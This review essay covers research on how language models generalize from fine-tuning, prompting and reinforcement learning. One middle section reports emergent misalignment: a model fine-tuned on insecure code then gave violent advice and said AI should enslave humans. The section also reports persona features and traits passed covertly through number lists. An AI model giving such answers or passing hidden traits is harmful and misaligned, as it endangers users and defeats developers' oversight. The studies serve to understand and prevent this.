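*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares putting new facts in a model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on them. The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and Berglund and colleagues' data about fictitious people. The model had to choose the right name from four. On reversed questions, it was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same data.

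The fine-tuned model did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 25 percent of the time. It always chose a name that had come at the end of training sentences. Fine-tuning had therefore taught it a real regularity in the data, which names come last, but this regularity led to wrong answers.

The reversal curse weakened when the new facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced its words with invented ones, so that "gruds" stood for dogs and "abmes" for mammals, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning on these, the model did better than chance on reversed facts, though worse than with the articles in its prompt. The researchers suggest that other sentences helped the model link the facts indirectly. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings"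 can associate eagles with birds through wings. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, the model had difficulty inferring its consequences, whether it was fine-tuned on the articles or given them in its prompt.

As a remedy, the researchers put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on reversals of facts about the fictitious people, and better on several other tests. This doesn't show that fine-tuning taught the model to reverse facts, because a model drew the inferences while the facts were in its prompt, and fine-tuning then stored statements that already ran in the right direction.

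### Facts that no single document states

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something that none of the new documents mentions. In *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 learned about five places with names such as "City 50337". Each training example gave only a distance or compass direction between one of these places and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, which was not enough to locate the place. One distance puts the place on a circle around the known city, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third can rule out one of them.

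After about 5,000 examples per place, the models named the real city 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned models. Random guessing among the five cities, which included Paris and Lagos, would have been right 20 percent of the time. The models also gave the right local food an average probability of 57 percent when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. They did both without writing out any reasoning, and the training data contained no questions about names or food.

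A second experiment used 19 simple functions with meaningless names. The models saw only inputs and outputs, for instance that a certain function turns 19 into 6. Afterwards they could write a correct definition of most of the functions, such as "divide by 3 and round down". They could also work backwards from an output to an input, although training had always put the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the models already knew how to invert functions, whereas they have to learn a link between two invented names from nothing.

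Models also learned to define functions such as x + 883, which is unlikely to have appeared often in their earlier training. But they struggled when a function combined multiplication and addition. They also did poorly, though better than the baseline, when the data mixed the outputs of two unnamed functions.

On every task, GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in the prompt and no written reasoning than it did after fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict Lampinen and colleagues, because the tasks make different demands. A model needs to find only one sentence to reverse a stated fact, but it needs at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The probabilities that the fine-tuned models assigned to the two answers correctly separated 22 of 24 cases.

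The models probably relied heavily on existing knowledge of the cities. A model that can already estimate distances from Paris could reduce its loss on thousands of examples at once by treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris. It could then use what it learned earlier about Paris to answer questions about the country and the food. This is only a guess, because the researchers did not look inside the models, but it would explain how training on a narrow set of distances led to correct answers about meals.

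### New facts in the wrong places

Training on a new fact can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, wrote 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords. One text about imaginary hurricanes associates joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text also suggested vermilion as a colour for polluted water, sand and human skin.

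The researchers measured this spread as

average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

over prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". If training raises the probability of "vermilion" after such a prompt from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100. They trained a model separately on each text and looked for properties of the text that predicted the ratio.

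The best predictor of whether a keyword spread was the probability the model gave it in the new text before training. Keywords spread when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and spread little when it was higher. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts and was tested with the same prompts for all of them, so the pattern doesn't just reflect rare words having more room to become likelier. It appeared in three families of models (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama), and showing a model the text three times, spaced well apart, was enough to produce it.

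Sun and colleagues then rewrote the 48 texts that had caused the most spread, so that each led up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas. Spread fell by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in the other two models, and the models still learned the original texts. Rewriting also adds other material, but plain rewording and adding logical consequences both worked less well, which supports the idea that surprise causes the spread.

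A model can memorize a text without spreading its contents much. When the researchers discarded the largest 8 percent of the weight changes in PaLM 2, spread fell by a median of 96 percent while memorization remained largely intact. They could not explain why. Texts that PaLM 2 memorized more strongly also spread more, but this was not true of Gemma or Llama, so the three models may not share a single mechanism.

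### Insecure code and general misconduct

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger side effect than a misplaced colour, extending findings that the group first reported in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with uncommented code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to give violent or illegal advice and to assert that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave such answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent before fine-tuning. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

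Betley and colleagues conclude that the change depends on the intent the answers imply, not on the flawed code alone. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. The effect also appeared in a model fine-tuned directly after pretraining on text, so it doesn't require the later training that makes a model a polite assistant.

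One explanation starts from the pretraining text, which contains the words of many kinds of people, including villains and people who give malicious advice. To predict this text well, a model has to represent these characters, or *personas*. Fine-tuning on bad answers could then make an existing malicious persona more active, because that is an easy way to make the bad answers more probable. The model would then also show that persona's other habits.

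Bayes' rule gives a simplified version of this account, much like Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning. Suppose a malicious persona starts at odds of one to a million against a helpful one, and each unrequested security flaw is ten times as likely to come from the malicious one. Six answers with such flaws make the odds even. If the user asked for the flaw, both personas are equally likely to supply it, so the odds don't change, which fits the control experiment. By this calculation, 6,000 examples should have made the malicious persona practically certain. But GPT-4o still answered acceptably 80 percent of the time, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

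### Evidence for personas

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then steered the models with each feature, adding it to the original model's activity or subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity.

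The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. The increase in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the study. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. Later fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment. This is easier to explain if the first round of fine-tuning amplified an existing persona than if it built a new one.

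*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) strengthens the case that the personas exist before harmful fine-tuning. It identifies a small set of directions in the internal activity of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any such fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to 0.0 percent. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. These two interventions test whether the directions cause misalignment, though only in one model.

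It is harder to show that the personas come from particular kinds of text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web pages for the text that activated them most. They found text featuring villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic or cynical opinion pieces. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the pages came from a different collection, and the models may not have been trained on them.

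The researchers then fine-tuned models on the pages themselves, lightly cleaned and presented as answers to questions. At most 4.6 percent of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32 percent were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that another language model wrote, inspired by the same pages, gave up to 10.4 percent misaligned answers, with fewer than 10 percent incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random pages gave 4.0 percent misaligned answers in the same model. The subject of the pages therefore mattered, but so did either the form of the examples or some quality of machine-written prose, and the experiment doesn't show which.

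Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test would be to add or remove such pages during pretraining, which they did not have the resources to do. Without that test, the experiments show that persona features exist before harmful fine-tuning and can control its effects, but they only suggest which texts produced those features.

### Distance from the training examples

A rival account treats emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization that weakens with distance. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded a model's internal activity on 822 prompts before any harmful fine-tuning. They computed how far each prompt lay from the average of the fine-tuning examples:

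distance = 1 − cos(prompt, average of training examples)

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that after fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training examples drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was only −0.07 in the models before fine-tuning, so the closer prompts were not just more likely to draw harmful answers from any model. The −0.73 correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the best-performing layer, and the link for single prompts is probably weaker. The paper also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

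The form of the examples also matters on this account. Li and colleagues rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping their content, and misalignment rates fell by 52.5 percent on average. Betley and colleagues had found a similar dependence on form in testing, where their models gave more harmful answers when the questions asked for replies in the form of code.

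Li and colleagues also argue against a single, general "evil persona". When they told models to act maliciously instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. The results varied widely across the four models. In Olmo, the instruction and the fine-tuning gave almost the same correlation (−0.66 and −0.65), while in Gemma, the correlation under the instruction had the opposite sign from the one under fine-tuning.

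A stronger argument comes from an attempt to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a "misalignment direction" found in a model trained on insecure code. This raised the medical model's misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered them to 1.3 percent.

These results rule out the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's character completely and in the same way whatever the dataset. They are compatible with the model having several persona features that become active mainly in situations resembling the training examples. The persona account describes what fine-tuning amplifies, and distance from the training examples helps predict where the effects will appear.

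The same examples also affect some models more than others. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, but about 50 percent misaligned answers in GPT-4.1. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights and found that size and initial alignment predicted how susceptible they were. Better-aligned models deteriorated more, perhaps partly because they had more alignment to lose. The 6,000 examples alone could not predict these differences.

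### Traits carried by lists of numbers

Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training a model on lists of numbers written by another model instructed to be evil. Many of those numbers, such as 666 and 911, had meanings. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect called *subliminal learning*, in which the numbers have no apparent connection to what the model learns from them.

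Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

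A person reading the lists for their meaning could not predict that the student would acquire a preference for cats. The lists can still carry information, because the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher produces. One hypothesis is that the probabilities of some words and numbers are entangled inside the model, so that raising one also raises the other. A student with the same weights as the teacher has the same entanglements, so it could match the teacher's digits by making the same internal change, and acquire the preference for cats along with it. Earlier work cited by Nief and colleagues supports the first part of this explanation. The effect disappeared when researchers excluded from the loss the tokens on which teacher and student made different predictions.

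Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the method of fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. The prompts told the student it was either Qwen (its real identity) or ChatGPT. Before training, the student mentioned wolves 8.9 percent of the time.

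| Prompt in training | Prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The student acquired the preference at intermediate ranks. The preference mostly vanished when the test prompt differed from the training prompt, and it also vanished when the researchers adjusted all the weights. In the cat and eagle experiments, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect. The student had apparently learned to produce the teacher's digits and express the unrelated preference whenever that word was present.

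The paper's title goes somewhat further than its evidence. The new experiments show that the effect is fragile in small open models, but not that it needs LoRA everywhere. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method. Whether or not the effect always needs LoRA, the same lists can change one student and leave another untouched, so no one can predict the result from the lists alone.

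### Which features predict usable learning

Repetition predicts whether a model can recall a fact much better than it predicts whether the model can use it. Three presentations of a surprising word were enough to make models produce it in response to the wrong prompts, but training on 30 wordings of a fact did not help models state it in reverse. More examples do help when each one contains only a little evidence, as with the coins and the distances between cities.

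Variety in the training text helps if it covers the way people will later need the fact. Berglund and colleagues' paraphrases all kept the original order, and the models answered new questions only in that order. Lampinen and colleagues added text that included reversals and inferences, which brought large gains. Variety can also broaden effects that a developer would rather keep narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased misalignment.

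For isolated facts about new names, the direction in which they are stated has been the most dependable predictor of what a model can do with them. Direction matters less when related facts let the model reach the answer another way, or when the model already knows how to reverse the relation, as with simple functions.

How well new facts fit what the model already knows has the widest influence on what it can do with them, and is also the hardest factor to measure from the text. Models seem to connect scattered examples more easily when the examples involve a known city or a familiar kind of function, and a persona may help them connect examples of bad advice in the same way. Poor fit also has an effect, since the words a model finds least probable spread furthest into its other outputs. Models can also take account of where a statement comes from. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites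 experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that other training data had shown to be reliable.

Sun and colleagues' keyword probability and Li and colleagues' distance both measure fit before training, but they require running the model on the new text. None of these experiments varied repetition, wording, direction and fit independently for the same set of facts, so the relative importance of these factors is unknown. Anyone who claims that a model has learned a fact should at least specify the direction of the question and the form of the prompt, because changing either one was enough to make a successful model fail.

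## Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities to a pretrained model

In *reinforcement learning* on checkable answers, a model trains on text it writes itself, rather than on text from people or other models as in the fine-tuning experiments above. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer (or runs tests, if the answer is code), and training makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable. This stage accounts for much of the skill at mathematics and programming of reasoning models such as o1-preview.

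Reinforcement learning with a checker is also a good test of the claim that the statistics of the training text limit what a model can ever do, because the checker shows only whether an answer is right, not how to reach it. If the model learns to solve problems it could not solve at all before, the pretraining text did not set the limit. If it only becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, the text may have set the limit.

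### What a reward does to a probability

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem. If r is the reward for one attempt, either 1 or 0, the attempt's weight in training is

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets a weight of −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

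Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, work out where training with such a penalty should end. Let p(y) be the original probability of an output y, q(y) its new probability, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training maximizes

Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

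The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero, with a constant λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

R(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) − β − λ = 0

and therefore

q(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(R/β), so an output that starts at probability zero stays there, however large its reward.

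If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts would then be right 96 percent of the time, and one that was right once in a million would be right 2.2 percent of the time. A large gain in test scores can therefore come from reweighting answers the model could already give.

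### Effective support

The zero in this result never occurs in practice, because a language model gives every output some probability. But training can reward only the answers it samples, and as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out, many correct answers are too improbable to turn up. If a correct answer has probability s, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is

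1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A model's *effective support* is the set of outputs it produces often enough to be found with a stated number of samples. An answer with a probability of one in a million, for example, has about a 0.026 percent chance of appearing in 256 samples and about a 1.6 percent chance in 16,384. Li and Liu call this set accessible support and use it to distinguish two possible effects of training. *Elicitation* makes outputs within the support more probable, and *creation* brings new outputs into it. They stress that the name of the algorithm isn't enough to tell which has happened, since reward training may only elicit, while ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may create.

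The formula also assumes that training can set the probability of each output independently. In a real network, all outputs depend on the same weights, so training on easy problems can raise the probability of solving hard ones that never earned a reward. Most of the dispute about reinforcement learning is over how far this effect extends, which is an empirical question.

### Base models with many attempts

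*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With one attempt, the reinforcement-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook the reinforcement-trained ones on every mathematics benchmark. The base version of a model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points on the Minerva benchmark at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

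Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, while lowering pass@256, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts, if training concentrates on some solutions at the expense of others. Suppose a base model has a 10 percent chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set and a 1 percent chance for each problem in the other half. If training raises the first figure to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent.

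Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. In a comparison on only two problems, they found that the reward-trained model's solutions were as probable under the base model as the likelier of the base model's own solutions. They also found that a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, so the limit was not a fixed property of the network. Their conclusion is about the training methods of early 2025, and they suggest that longer training or interaction with an environment might change it.

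### Longer training, composed functions and search agents

ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged reinforcement learning, was an early counterexample. Its developers argued that with enough training, a model could solve problems that its starting model failed even when sampled many times. The method periodically updates the penalty to use the current model in place of the original. In the formula above, the reward then multiplies the odds again after each update, so a second round would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer from 2.2 to 99.8 percent.

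Wu and colleagues, a team that included four of ProRL's developers, later compared the released models with their starting model question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did. Both models solved 2,388. On one hard graph-colouring task, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 12 to 96 percent, but both models reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, including a second graph-colouring task, ProRL still did better at the largest number of attempts tested.

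Some questions will change groups by luck. If both models have a success rate of exactly 1/n on a question, there is a 23 percent chance that only the trained model solves it in n attempts, and the same chance that only the starting model does. Because luck of this kind is equally likely to produce a gain or a loss, it can't explain the imbalance between 175 losses and 48 gains. ProRL did expand the effective support for some questions, but it narrowed it for more of them.

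Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result from an artificial task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of 25 string-transforming functions, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. They then trained it further without showing it the definitions, and tested it on chains of functions it had never practised combining.

| Further training | Correct on chains of two | Correct on chains of three |
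|---|---|---|
| Reward, single functions only | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reward, chains of two | 64% | 27% |
| Imitation of its own correct answers, chains of two | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The imitation method in the last row is *rejection fine-tuning*, which discards a model's wrong answers and trains it on the right ones with next-token prediction. After reward training on chains of two, accuracy on chains of four also rose, from 1 to 15 percent. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model had already learned Countdown's basic operations.

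Yuan and colleagues report that pass@k also rose substantially on chains where the starting model's pass@k had been near zero. But the starting model had been trained on a lot of code, which contains many nested function calls, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a tendency to compose functions that the model had already learned in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning may have more room to improve *agents*, which are models that act in several steps with tools. *KARL* (2026), from the company Databricks, describes an agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. After three rounds of reward training, the better of its two answers scored higher on average than the best of the base model's 16. In a related experiment, the developers left out of the reward training the problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training, 37.2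 percent of those problems became at least partly solvable.

However, 16 attempts are too few to distinguish a problem a model can't solve from one it rarely solves. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85 percent of cases. If training raised its success rate to 10 percent, it would succeed at least once in 81 percent of cases, and training would seem to have made an impossible problem solvable. *KARL* shows a large and useful improvement, but base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up with the trained models.

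### Lucky guesses and the choice of benchmark

Allowing a model many attempts at each problem can overstate its ability, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing also favours whichever model gives more varied answers, which is usually the base model. Wu and colleagues report that with 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 93.3 percent of the 2024 AIME and an earlier ProRL model solved 83.3 percent. That is a difference of three questions on a 30-question test, which a few lucky guesses could explain.

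Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to check whether it had reached correct answers by luck. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 questions less than 5 percent of the time, and for 24 of these it had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. On the AIME, it had done so for five of six such questions, after the researchers excluded one unclear case. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Luck therefore inflates the base models' scores on some benchmarks but does not explain the general pattern.

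The sampling method also affects the comparison. Yue and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which gives some outputs a probability of zero. A reward-trained model usually concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so its answers vary less than the base model's under the same settings. When Yue and colleagues made the reward-trained model's sampling as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

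A benchmark that mixes problems of different difficulty can also hide new skills. If a base model already solves nearly every problem within a few hundred attempts, pass@k can barely rise, and a gain on the few remaining problems hardly changes the average. Yuan and colleagues call this the "reranking illusion".

Pass@k also doesn't show what kind of solution a model has learned. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) sorted solutions to Countdown arithmetic puzzles by their structure. Models learned balanced expressions such as (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions such as 9 − (2 × (3 + 1)), where most of the operations are in the right-hand part. They also solved puzzles whose solution structures were absent from the reinforcement learning data.

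### Problems at the edge of competence

Much of the disagreement comes from not knowing what was in a model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by training models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each needing two to ten arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

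On problems of two to ten operations, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percent when reward training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. Those gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Reward training on problems that were far too hard brought no such gain.

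Difficulty matters so much because, with the GRPO weights, a group of eight attempts teaches the model something only if it contains both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 50 percent, 99 percent of groups contain both. At 1 percent, only 8 percent of groups do, and at one in 10,000, fewer than one group in a thousand does. Problems that the model always solves also teach it nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining text used a second setting, for example a school instead of a zoo, and included only the simplest problems in that setting. When such text made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the total, later reward training did not carry the model's skills over to the second setting. When it made up 1 percent, or roughly 100 million tokens, the skills did carry over, even for problems of 20 operations.

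These results are consistent with the evidence on both sides. A great deal of pretraining text resembles standard mathematics benchmarks, so reward training mostly makes the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. Yuan and colleagues' functions were new to the model, and chains of two were just hard enough for reward training to teach it something new.

### Knowing the parts and finding the whole

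Several studies have found that rewarding separate skills rarely teaches a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 percent on each of two mathematical skills after reward training, but usually failed on problems that needed both. Rewarding combinations works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3 to 69.4 percent in a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58.5 to 78.4 percent in one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

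The model still has to learn the separate skills somehow. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of invented people and asked questions that combine a fact in the model's weights with a fact in the prompt. For example, the model had to give the occupation of the business partner of a company's new editor, when the prompt named only the editor. After ordinary fine-tuning on these combined questions, accuracy was 90 percent on familiar sequences of relations, such as "business partner, then occupation", and 76 percent on new sequences of familiar relations. Accuracy fell to 18 percent when a question used a relation that was absent from the training questions.

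Reward training added almost nothing to that model. It helped a great deal when a model had first learned two skills separately, recalling facts and reading them from the prompt, and that model also did better on unfamiliar relations. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalize well. But the model with both skills already answered 24 to 35 percent of the questions that needed both before any reward training, so complete solutions were well within its effective support (the outputs it had a realistic chance of producing).

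Reward training does not always teach a model to combine skills it already has. The model in *Select and Improve* could already do each part of its task, a chain of calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), but it gained nothing from reward training without examples that combined the parts. After fine-tuning on two-part chains, reward training extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. *Select and Improve* notes that the failure without such examples conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

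Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers the explanation that reward training needs the model to produce a complete solution occasionally, and a model that can do every part may or may not produce one. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry, so F followed by G turns 12345 into 53451. Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways, then gave them identical reward training on chains of two to four operations. The table shows their single-attempt accuracy before and after the reward training.

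| Fine-tuning before reward training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |
| F only, then 300 chains | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |

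In the second row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly and failed every test chain in 64 attempts, yet only Gemma improved. Its logs record that before reward training it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which was apparently enough to start the learning. At that rate, about one success in 21,000 attempts, a model would fail all 9,600 attempts on the test problems 64 percent of the time, so a pass@64 of zero did not rule out the ability to solve them.

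Qu distinguishes three states of a base model. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reward training can make them more frequent. If it has the parts but almost never combines them into a complete solution, it first needs easier problems or examples of combinations. If it lacks a part, it needs to learn that part. The models in the last row of the table don't fit this scheme neatly, because they scored at most 1 percent when asked to perform G alone but used it correctly within some chains. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the parts improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions.

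### New shortcuts in a known grammar

A model may combine known steps more often without doing anything new. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) looked for new steps in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small transformer on an artificial grammar whose rules replace short strings with single symbols, for example *ae* with *c* and *bc* with *a*. The model then had to reduce long strings to one symbol within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only if the final symbol was right. On the harder problems, the full sequence of single steps exceeded the token limit.

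On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although these levels were harder than any in its training. It had learned to merge steps, for example by turning *bae* directly into *a*. These merged steps, which were absent from pretraining, appeared after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by round 12,500.

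Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many new steps, most of them invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the use of failures. If n of G attempts succeed, and a certain step occurs in a of the successes and b of the failures, GRPO pushes the step's probability in the direction of

a/n − b/(G − n)

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 succeed. An invalid shortcut appears in one of the 4 successes (25%) and 6 of the 12 failures (50%). GRPO trains on both groups and makes the shortcut rarer, because it is more common among the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so the model learns to imitate the shortcut in one of them.

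The pretraining data still mattered. When the researchers made reductions rarer in pretraining, merged steps never became common. They then restored the overall frequency of reductions but scattered them so that one less often followed another, and merged steps still didn't become common. The model needed to have seen reductions in sequence, which a count of how often each step occurs would not measure.

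The same method worked with Qwen3-4B, a full language model, on simplifying logical circuits. On four levels of problems too long to solve one step at a time within the length limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems per level in 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also correctly applied one simplification that nobody had demonstrated or required, in 7 of 9 cases. In both experiments, the length limit caused part of the difficulty, and the starting models might have solved more problems by single steps if allowed longer answers. The merged steps were still new, and within the stated budget the result is creation in Li and Liu's sense.

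### What pretraining still determines

These experiments contradict the limit claim if it means that a model can never become reliable at a task its base model fails in a thousand attempts. They support the weaker claim that the pretraining distribution determines where reward training can start. Gemma's six solved problems, the 1 percent of text in a second setting and the sequences of reductions all made later learning possible, and similar models without them learned little or nothing.

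As reinforcement learning continues, statistics of the original text explain less and less, because each update changes the model and the model's new attempts become the next training data. To predict the outcome, a distributional theory would also have to include the distribution of problems, the rule for rewards and the number of attempts per problem. In *KARL*, the agent also wrote the training questions. It searched a collection of documents for material, and the improved agent then wrote harder questions for the next round. The agent got new facts from the documents and learned from the grading which searches worked.

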